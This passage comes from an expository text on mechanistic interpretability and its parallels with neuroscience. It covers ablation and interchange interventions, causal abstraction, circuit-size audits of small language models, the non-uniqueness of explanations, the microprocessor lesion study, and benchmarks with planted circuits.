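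Knowing the task can sometimes replace the recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the fly's wiring and adjusted the unknown properties of its cells until it could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. They found that this approach is more likely to work when each neuron has few connections, as in real brains. This is consistent with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that wiring is often insufficient.

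### Which conclusions survive

A partial recording can be used to predict a network's output and show the overall shape of its activity during a simple task, provided the information is spread over many units. An investigator can partly check this by repeating the analysis with fewer of the recorded units. If half of them give the same result as all of them, recording more units of the same kind will probably not change it much. Arani and colleagues recommend this kind of scaling analysis as standard practice, and they used it to find that 172 neurons were too few for the monkey's hand.

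The check is much less useful for claims about mechanism, because an estimate can settle at the wrong value. If an unrecorded cell drives two recorded cells, one slightly later than the other, the earlier cell will seem to drive the later one whether she records 50 other cells or 500. To claim that one cell drives another, she needs to know the wiring, intervene on the cells, or at least record every cell that could be driving both.

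## What do interventions settle, and what do they leave open?

An investigator with white-box access to an artificial network can change its units as well as record them, so she doesn't have to infer from recordings alone which units affect which others. She can ablate a unit or perform an interchange intervention, which replaces some activations with those the network produces on another input. These two interventions test different claims, and the difference is easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

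### Testing a parity network

The counting network for XOR can track the parity of a whole string if it reads one bit at a time and combines each new bit with its last answer. Its two units start at 0. When the network reads a bit *x*, their activations change to

$$h_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2 + x), \qquad h_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2 + x - 1).$$

The output is still $h_1 - 2h_2$, which is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. On the string 011, the activations $(h_1, h_2)$ are (0,0), then (1,0), then (2,1), so the final output is 0. On any string, an odd count gives (1,0) and an even count gives (0,0) or (2,1).

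The investigator can start by ablating each unit in turn. With $h_2$ held at 0, the network outputs the number of ones, which is the right answer for 7 of the 64 six-bit strings. With $h_1$ held at 0, the output is always 0, which is right for 32. She can conclude that the network, as it stands, needs both units to get all 64 strings right. She can't conclude that either unit stores the parity, because removing a unit that the network needs for any other reason would also cause errors. She also shouldn't conclude from the lower score without $h_2$ that $h_2$ matters more, because the gap depends on how she scores the outputs. If she counts every output above 0.5 as "odd", the network gets 33 strings right without $h_2$ and 32 without $h_1$.

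An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction. In the version that He and colleagues used on parity networks, the network reads a three-bit base string in one run and a three-bit donor string in another. The investigator replaces the activations of some units in the base run with those from the donor run, and the network then reads three more bits. The intervention succeeds if the final output is the parity of the donor string and those last three bits together.

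Suppose the base is 011, the donor is 100 and the last bits are 011. The base run reaches (2,1) and the donor run reaches (1,0). Replacing both activations makes the final output 1, which is correct for 100011. Replacing only $h_1$ gives (1,1), and the final output is 0. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 such combinations of strings, and the results for all of them are:

| Units replaced | Successes out of 512 | Success rate |
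|---|---|---|
| Neither | 256 | 50% |
| $h_2$ only | 280 | 55% |
| $h_1$ only | 440 | 86% |
| Both | 512 | 100% |

We can now conclude that the two units together carry the parity, because the network continues exactly as if it had read the donor string. Ablation could not have shown this, because a wrong answer after ablation may have many more causes than an answer that follows the donor every time. The result still doesn't explain how the units compute the parity. Whether $h_1$ alone counts as carrying the parity also depends on the threshold, since it would pass at 80% but fail at 90%.

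### How ablation misleads

Redundancy can hide a component's role from ablation, as with the two identical cat detectors in the discussion of single units. It can also hide the role from interchange interventions. Suppose a network keeps three copies of the parity and outputs the majority. Ablating or replacing any one copy doesn't change the output. Replacing any two always succeeds, so there are three smallest sets that work and no reason to prefer one of them.

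Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role by putting the network into a state it never reaches in normal operation. Suppose a unit always has activation 5 and the next unit subtracts 5. Holding the first unit at zero ruins the output, although that unit carries no information about the string. An interchange intervention leaves the first unit at 5 and correctly shows no effect.

Researchers often hold a unit at its average activation instead of setting it to zero, but this too can replace the unit's information with a particular answer rather than erase it. Over the eight three-bit strings, the average of $h_1$ is 1, which is also its activation when the count is odd. Setting $h_1$ to 1 after the string 000 or 110 therefore makes the network answer "odd", even though the count is even in both.

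Interchange interventions use only activations that occur naturally, but they can still combine them in unnatural ways. In the example above, (1,1) combines two natural activations into a state that never arises in an unmodified run. If such an intervention fails, the remaining units may still hold the base's information, or the network may be unable to handle the mixture.

Researchers can guard against damage of this kind by comparing each intervention with a similar one that shouldn't matter. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) reviews two studies that use such comparisons. In one, researchers ablated units that encoded Q-values (estimates of how much reward an action will bring). The network then learned a combined task more slowly, but ablating other units had no such effect. In the other, researchers replaced the signals that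 an image sends through a network's recurrent connections with the signals from an image of an object in a different place. If the network uses location to recognise objects, this should reduce its accuracy more than a control replacement does.

### Causal abstraction

When interchange interventions succeed, researchers usually want to claim that the network implements a certain algorithm. The algorithm in the parity example is the two-state parity machine, whose state we can call *P*. Let $\tau$ be a map that translates (0,0) and (2,1) as "even" and (1,0) as "odd". If *F* gives the network's next state and *A* gives the algorithm's, the translation works when

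$$\tau(F(\mathbf{h},x)) = A(\tau(\mathbf{h}),x).$$

Running the network for one step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for one step.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this agreement also holds under interventions. Setting *P* to "odd" must have the same effect on the algorithm's answers as setting the units to (1,0) has on the network's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory as a foundation for interpretability, compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, which people explain with a few large-scale variables although each contains huge numbers of densely connected small-scale ones.

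*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out versions of the definition that differ in how freely the map may combine units. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and no two groups overlap. This is too strict for many networks. In the second of the two coloured-object networks, for example, both units respond to both colour and size. A distributed abstraction lets the investigator apply an invertible transformation to a layer's activations before dividing them into groups. In that network, a rotation is enough. To turn a small blue object red, she moves its activations from (0,4) along the colour direction by (3,−4), which gives (3,0), the network's state for a small red object. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent.

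### The smallest change that works

The test that Gurushankar and Grover proposed in 2021 also relies on interventions, each defined as a change to what one node computes at one moment. The investigator must condense what she knows into a program of at most *M* bits. Given a desired new behaviour, the program must output a smallest set of interventions that produces it, or report that no set of up to *L* interventions will. The program may try out at most *Q* sets of interventions on the system.

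One of their examples is the network for the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Each node feeds two nodes in the next stage, so a node two stages before the end affects four outputs. To change a given group of four outputs and no others, the program goes back two stages from any of the four and tries changing the node there. No single intervention can change exactly three outputs, because three is not a power of two, so the program can rule out that case immediately. The program is short because it uses the network's structure instead of a list of every possible change.

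This test also requires knowing the function that relates the parts to the output, not only whether each part raises or lowers it. In their simplified model of part of the brain's reward circuit, one group of cells strengthens the signals to two other areas, and another group weakens them. An experimenter can adjust both signals with one intervention if both areas receive the difference between the two groups' activity, but she may need two if one area receives the ratio instead. The direction of every effect is the same in both cases, so she can't identify the smallest set of interventions from the directions alone.

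Requiring the *smallest* set of sites makes sense for brains, where each site may require surgery. Gurushankar and Grover concede that they can find no natural reason to require it for artificial networks, which are easy to edit in many places at once. Their proof that no algorithm can always pass the test applies only to nodes that can take infinitely many values. If the number of values is finite, as it is in real machines, the problem is decidable, though it may still take far too long to solve.

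### Circuit sizes in trained networks

He and colleagues used interchange interventions to measure how many components carry an answer. For a set *S* of components, let $\mu_S$ be the share of interventions that succeed. The circuit size at a threshold $\tau$ (here a number, not a map) is the size of the smallest set that does better than the threshold:

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}.$$

The parity network above has a circuit size of 2 at 90% and 1 at 80%.

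Their 30 trained parity networks had six hidden units each, few enough to test every set of units on all 512 combinations of strings. The circuit size at 90% ranged from two to four, although all the networks were equally accurate. The size also changed during training. In one network it dropped from four to three, while accuracy was 100% just before and just after.

They then studied OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which another group had trained identically except for the random seed. The components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Each model has 144 of them. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The donor prompt repeats "Mary" instead, so its correct answer is "John". At the last word, the researchers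 replaced the outputs of some heads with those from the donor prompt and checked whether the model now preferred "John". They did this for every combination of each model's 14 most influential heads, on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

| Model | Task accuracy | Success with best two heads | Success with best three heads | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
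| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small differs greatly from the other models, since its best two heads succeed less than half the time. But it was also trained with a different recipe, so the difference can't be attributed to the random seed. The five models that differ only in seed are a fairer comparison, and they all have the same circuit size at the 90% threshold. Their circuit sizes differ only at 95%, because the best pair of heads succeeds about 91% of the time in two models and about 96% or more in the other three. Counting layers from 0, each pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Changing the seed alone therefore seems to have produced variations on one circuit, and describing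 them as "two heads or three" exaggerates the difference.

A circuit size of two means that the answer passes through as few as two heads on its way to the last word. It doesn't show that those heads compute the answer alone, because the outputs that the researchers copied from the donor prompt already reflect everything the earlier layers did with that prompt.

The researchers also studied seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. Three Qwen2.5 models each named the capital of a given country with at least 99.9% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had three heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, two in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 3-billion-parameter model, so it didn't consistently grow or shrink with model size.

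These audits had no table of exact success rates to check against. The researchers searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot, and then registered their claims along with the number of interventions they expected each would take to establish. A typical claim was that at most three heads are enough at 90%. Each test then used newly drawn prompts. They audited 223 claims and certified 220, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which they had set to cover 80%. The three claims they didn't certify all concerned models from the SmolLM2 family. Failure to certify a claim means only that the evidence never became strong enough, so the claim may still be true.

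### Why "no smaller set" costs more

To establish that some set of three heads is enough, a researcher needs one set that works. To establish that no smaller set is enough, she has to rule out every single head and every pair. For the smallest Qwen model's knowledge of capitals, these were the costs:

| Claim at the 90% threshold | Sets to test | Interventions used |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of three heads is enough | 1 that works | 100 |
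| No single head is enough | 336 | 800 |
| No pair of heads is enough | 56,280 | 114,148 |

Each pair took only about two interventions to test. A pair that works more than 90% of the time will fail twice in a row less than 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to dismiss most pairs. Testing thousands of pairs doesn't require a stricter standard, because the researcher would be wrong to conclude that no pair is enough only if a pair that is enough failed its own test by chance.

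The total is large because there are many pairs, and it grows quickly with the size of the set. The same model has more than six million sets of three heads. He and colleagues could therefore determine the exact circuit size at 90% in only six of their 16 combinations of model and task. In the largest model, they could establish only that between two and seven heads carry the answer in the task with the names.

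Positive claims can also take many interventions to certify if the best set barely passes. In the model from seed 81, where the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, certifying that two heads are enough at a 90% threshold took a median of 391 interventions. In GPT-2 small, where the best three succeed 90.5% of the time, certifying that three are enough took about 94,000. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, because the information distance shrinks with the square of that gap.

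Researchers usually take the shortcut of testing their candidate sets on a batch of prompts and accepting the claim if the best set's success rate is above the threshold. He and colleagues tried this on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The shortcut accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Such errors are expected, since a set that really succeeds 89.5% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding more than 90 times out of 100. Their own test accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits. A shortfall of half a point may not matter much in itself, but it matters if the researcher then reports that one model needs two heads and another needs three.

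### Does complete access give one explanation?

A certified set of heads shows where the answer passes but not which algorithm produces it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether an investigator who can test everything will find only one explanation. They distinguish two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, the investigator finds a part of the network that can do the task by itself, then works out what its units compute. In the algorithm-first strategy, she starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network where the results of interchange interventions match it.

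They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for explanations. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 readings of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms, although there are 56 ways to write XOR with AND, OR and NOT at the depth they allowed. It found 159 places in the network where one of the algorithms matched perfectly under interchange interventions, with at least one place for each algorithm.

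Such numbers can arise when a network contains two mechanisms for the same task. Suppose a network runs the counting network and the comparing network side by side, adds their outputs, and answers "yes" when the sum is above 0.5. Each half still gives the right answers when the other is removed, so both count as perfect circuits even though they use different algorithms.

For the other example, suppose a network computes

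$$h_a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5), \qquad y = 3h_a - 4h_b.$$

$h_a$ is 0, 1 or 2 and $h_b$ is 0, 0.5 or 1.5 when the input contains zero, one or two ones, respectively. XOR means "OR but not AND", so we can read $h_a$ as OR (anything above 0) and $h_b$ as AND (anything above 1), or we can read $h_a$ as AND and $h_b$ as OR. Both readings fit every activation and every output.

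The two examples are different kinds of ambiguity. In the network with two halves, both explanations can be true, because the network does the task twice and a full account would mention both. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so some of their thousands may be partial descriptions of one redundant mechanism. The OR and AND readings do conflict, but an interchange intervention can decide between them. If we take $h_a$ from the input (1,1) and leave the rest of the network on (0,0), the output is 6, which means "yes", as the OR reading predicts and the AND reading does not. The OR reading correctly predicts the output for every such swap. So part of the circuit-first total reflects a weaker test, but the 159 algorithm-first matches had already passed the interchange test.

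As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network.

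The number of explanations per logic gate fell as a network was trained to compute more gates at once, up to about four. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks. But if a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had any perfect circuits, it had at least 3,209 in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

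Nobody can repeat such a search on a large model, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than $10^{43}$ subsets. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and conclude that checking every circuit in a complex model is intractable. Such hardness results usually concern the worst case, and a good search can still quickly find one small set that works, as He and colleagues' searches did. These results are a more serious obstacle to showing that a circuit is the smallest or the only one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) brings provable guarantees to automated circuit discovery. He and colleagues place it in the tradition of neural-network verification, which aims to prove that a property holds throughout a region of cases instead of testing a sample.

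### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

The number of possible explanations also depends on which maps from activations to an algorithm's variables the investigator allows. Most researchers use linear maps such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak assumptions.

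The assumptions are roughly that different inputs produce different activations and that some pattern of activations produces each possible output. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from its activations and calculate whatever variable the algorithm uses. After the swap, it can convert the result back into activations that produce the required answer. The map itself performs the computation, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the network never learned.

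Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the task with the two names. With powerful non-linear maps, interchange interventions matched the algorithm 100% of the time in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Earlier researchers had found, in a different task about whether pairs of objects are equal, that a network's first layer was easier to match to an algorithm than later ones. That pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful maps.

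### Living with several explanations

The obvious response is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. The justification is the same as for a linear probe: the next layer could easily extract what a linear map finds. But a linear map could miss part of the mechanism, because a network may store some information in non-linear form, and Sutter and colleagues cite a growing number of apparent cases. They call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

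In the same study, simpler maps became enough for a perfect match as the Pythia models trained, which suggests a partial solution. Researchers could report the success rate for maps of increasing complexity in both the trained network and an untrained one. If a match needs only a simple map in the trained network but a very complicated one in the untrained network, that is evidence that training put the algorithm there. Without that comparison, even a 100% match provides very little evidence of this.

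Restricting the map won't leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested only mappings that assign each variable to its own group of units, which is stricter than allowing any rotation, and still found 159 matches. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. They point out that it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

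Another response is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework by Vilas and others, based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers build explanations at several levels and try to refute them. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation with five dimensions. The OR and AND readings show why using several tests can help, since two explanations that do equally well on one test may perform differently on another. An extra test helps only if the rival explanations predict different results, so the best test depends on which explanations remain.

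Researchers can also accept several explanations at once. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that came to centre on whether this is enough. Makelov and others argued that an intervention can change the output through a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed them to predict and manipulate the network.

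Suppose a layer has three units. Units *a* and *c* are both 1 when the count is odd and 0 when it is even, and unit *d* is 0 for every input. The output is *c* + 2*d*, so it doesn't depend on *a*. An investigator swaps activations along the direction that combines *a* and *d* equally. If the base is even and the donor is odd, *a* and *d* both become 0.5, and the output changes from 0 to 1. If the base is odd and the donor is even, *d* becomes −0.5, and the output changes from 1 to 0. The intervention succeeds every time, although it combines a unit that doesn't affect the output with one that is never normally active. The investigator can use this direction to control the answer, but would be wrong to infer that the network needs *a* and *d* to track the parity, because removing both units wouldn't change its answers.

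## Do the methods work on systems that are already understood?

An investigator with several explanations of a trained network has no known correct explanation to compare them with, but she can test her methods on a system she already understands. Researchers have done this with a computer chip, standard vision networks, and small transformers that they trained to carry out a chosen algorithm. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem that neuroscientists face without such a system. They need data to tell whether an analysis method is useful, but they must test the method before they can tell whether the data are useful.

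### Experiments on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches). This map was enough to simulate the chip, so Jonas and Kording could record from every transistor and damage any of them. Their three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, and the simulated chip ran only the first ten seconds of each.

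Engineers already have a good explanation of this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, these signals connect two eight-bit registers to the arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead anyone towards this explanation.

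They first used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types, based on their connections in the wiring diagram. One type stored bits, two mostly turned 1s into 0s and vice versa, and another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These differences in role are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so it would be a mistake to treat the groups like types of cell. One also can't tell from the groups that the chip follows instructions.

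For the lesions, they fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Some of the 186 may seem specific to Donkey Kong only because of which games were tested. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracts while it starts up, a transistor needed only for subtraction would seem specific to it until someone tried a fourth game that also subtracts. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already made a similar point with a story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card, which is true but doesn't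 explain how a computer works.

To measure tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike" and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If the chip runs different code when the screen is dark, the transistors that this code uses will look tuned to darkness.

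A search for correlations among 64 transistors found that most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as in many recordings of nerve cells. Yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. A single XOR gate can produce this pattern. If its two inputs are random bits, any two of its three signals (the inputs and the output) are independent. But the number of signals that are on is always 0 or 2, whereas three independent signals would give 1 or 3 half the time. So the pattern is a sign that the parts interact, but we can learn little from it about what they compute.

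Averaging the activity in each region of the chip produced rhythms that differed between regions and looked much like brain recordings. These rhythms are by-products of running the program. Jonas and Kording also used the averages to test for Granger causality, which is when one region's past activity improves predictions of another's beyond what the second region's own past provides. Some of the results were correct, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But the test also linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

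Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These patterns correspond to real variables, but they don't show what the chip does between one clock tick and the next. Jonas and Kording also had help that a physiologist would lack. They had the list of 25 signals and chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

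### Was it a fair test?

The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop accused Jonas of attacking a straw man, while others said they had had the same idea years earlier. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between brains and microprocessors misleading. He saw no reason to expect the same methods to work on both, because brains vary from one occasion to the next, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn.

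Jonas and Kording accept that a processor is not a brain but argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is deterministic, it has one kind of component instead of hundreds, and they could record all of it without error. This answers the points about variability and redundancy well, since both make lesions harder to interpret. It is less convincing for methods that rely on something brains may have and the chip lacks. For instance, a regional average is more useful if neighbouring cells do similar jobs. The study therefore shows that these methods can produce brain-like results while giving almost no insight, but it does not show how often this happens when they are used on brains.

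A different complaint is that three games are a poor set of behaviours. Each one involves nearly everything the chip can do, and Krakauer and colleagues would want an experimenter to separate the component processes first. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say the lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled which code it was running. They didn't do this because biologists can rarely get an animal to perform one computation at a time. They tested what they call the "naïve use" of the methods, so their results don't count against a physiologist who designs her tasks well.

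Jonas and Kording could also have run better experiments. In NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that they never stimulated small groups of components. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor to learn what it does, then move up to gates, and then to modules such as adders. The simplest adder takes two bits and outputs their sum and a carry. Four trials are enough to find that the sum is the XOR of the inputs and the carry is 1 only when both inputs are 1. An adder for two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, so it would be better to guess that it adds and test the guess. The experimenter would also have to know which transistors belong to the adder. Benster concedes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of modules.

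Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor one at a time, so more single lesions would not have helped. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* treats their experiment as a test of the common assumption that enough single lesions will reveal the causes of a behaviour. It argues against that assumption because the parts of a network are linked, so damage at one site can change activity at distant ones.

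Jonas and Kording conclude that more data will not be enough without better theories and methods. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders, for example, could have searched for one. They also suggest that neuroscientists test new methods on processors, arguing that a method that can't cope with a simple chip is unlikely to work on a brain. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that he didn't necessarily disagree with their doubts about current methods.

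### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Artificial networks are closer to brains than a processor is, and many neuroscientists use them as models of the visual cortex. They show the same images to a network and an animal, and score how well the network's activations match the neural recordings. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) found that very different networks get almost the same score. In three of the four visual areas tested, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was only about 0.02. Either these networks are equally good models of the cortex, or the scores can't distinguish good models from bad ones.

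Han and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain with a known network. They used six architectures: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a transformer, and a "mixer" that combines information from all parts of the image through fully connected layers. Each served in turn as the target, and all six were candidate models of it. The candidate with the target's architecture had been trained on the same images from different starting weights, except for the mixer, where the target and candidate had identical weights. The researchers showed both networks 3,200 images and sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the target. This is far easier than working with an animal, because the target's architecture is among the candidates, the responses contain no noise, and physiologists typically record only a few hundred cells.

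Han and colleagues tested two scores: linear regression, which predicts each target unit from a weighted sum of the candidate's activations, and CKA, the similarity measure for whole populations. With regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of three of the targets. The most troubling error was that CORnet-S, a recurrent network, scored higher than the correct architecture on some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A physiologist with the same scores would have inferred recurrent connections that don't exist. Han and colleagues point to an earlier study that argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted the recordings better.

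CKA always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when the researchers used every unit in the target layer instead of 3,000. It also depended on the images. They measured how clearly a score picks out the right network by

$$\frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the right network's score and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average of the others. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, give 0.14. Photographs and pictures of objects gave higher values than images of texture and noise, even for early layers. But there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 in each of the other sets, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

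Scientists rarely expect their candidates to include the brain's exact architecture, so they are more likely to ask whether the brain uses something like convolution or something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets that were not among the candidates. The two classes did not differ significantly on 15 target layers with CKA and on 10 with regression. Even where the classes differed, individual networks varied so much that someone who tested only a few could easily pick the wrong class.

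Scores also have little room to improve. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted the brain recordings at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so even the right architecture might not score clearly higher than the others. Han and colleagues recommend checking the anatomy separately and designing images to which rival architectures should respond differently. For instance, if each unit in a network responds to only a small patch of the image, the early layers should show no interaction between distant parts of the image.

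### Networks with planted algorithms

Researchers can know a network's architecture without knowing the algorithm it runs. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows what every part is for. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are *x*. For the text *x a x c*, the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The transformer can mark each *x* with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, then use an attention head to average the marks up to each position.

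Compiled networks look little like trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used interchange interventions to train new transformers to carry out known algorithms. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the network, swapped in values from another input at matching places in the algorithm and the network, and adjusted the network's weights until the outputs agreed.

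This is not enough, because unassigned components can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2, and the network has an assigned component $a = x$, two unassigned components $u = x$ and $v = -x$, and the output $3a + u + v + 2$. Since *u* and *v* cancel, swapping *a* always gives the right result. But if *x* is 1 and we replace *u* with its activation for *x* = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped an unassigned component. The resulting collection has 86 transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task with the two names.

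They used 16 of these networks to compare methods that search for circuits, here meaning sets of edges, or connections between components. Each method ranks the edges, and its score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The ACDC algorithm, which tests edges by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can remove. A random score from ACDC's results was higher than a random score from subnetwork probing's about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had shown no clear difference between the two. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients, but the results showed no clear difference between ACDC and a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradients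 over several steps (integrated gradients).

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods on one planted network and four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, with no known circuit, they measured faithfulness instead. If *m* is the model's preference for the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

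$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every component is replaced by its activation on another input. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark's "distance" is the average gap between *f* and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. On the task with the two names, the results included these:

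| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | Llama 3.1 8B (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Intervening on each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
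| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The best method recovers much of the planted circuit, but far from perfectly. The methods also rank differently on the two kinds of score. Information flow routes, which keep an edge if one component's output resembles the next one's input, match the input version of integrated gradients on the planted circuit but do worse than random on Llama. Intervening on each edge gives the best result in the table for GPT-2 small but the worst for the planted circuit, where it scores far below chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Neither reason obviously explains such a low score.

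Faithful circuits may often contain the wrong edges, or one planted network may be too few to judge by. The random ranking scored 0.44, although chance is 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little.

The benchmark's other half asks whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carried one. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the donor is 30 + 47, which needs no carry. Swapping only the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. For multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right answer. These are the percentages of swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

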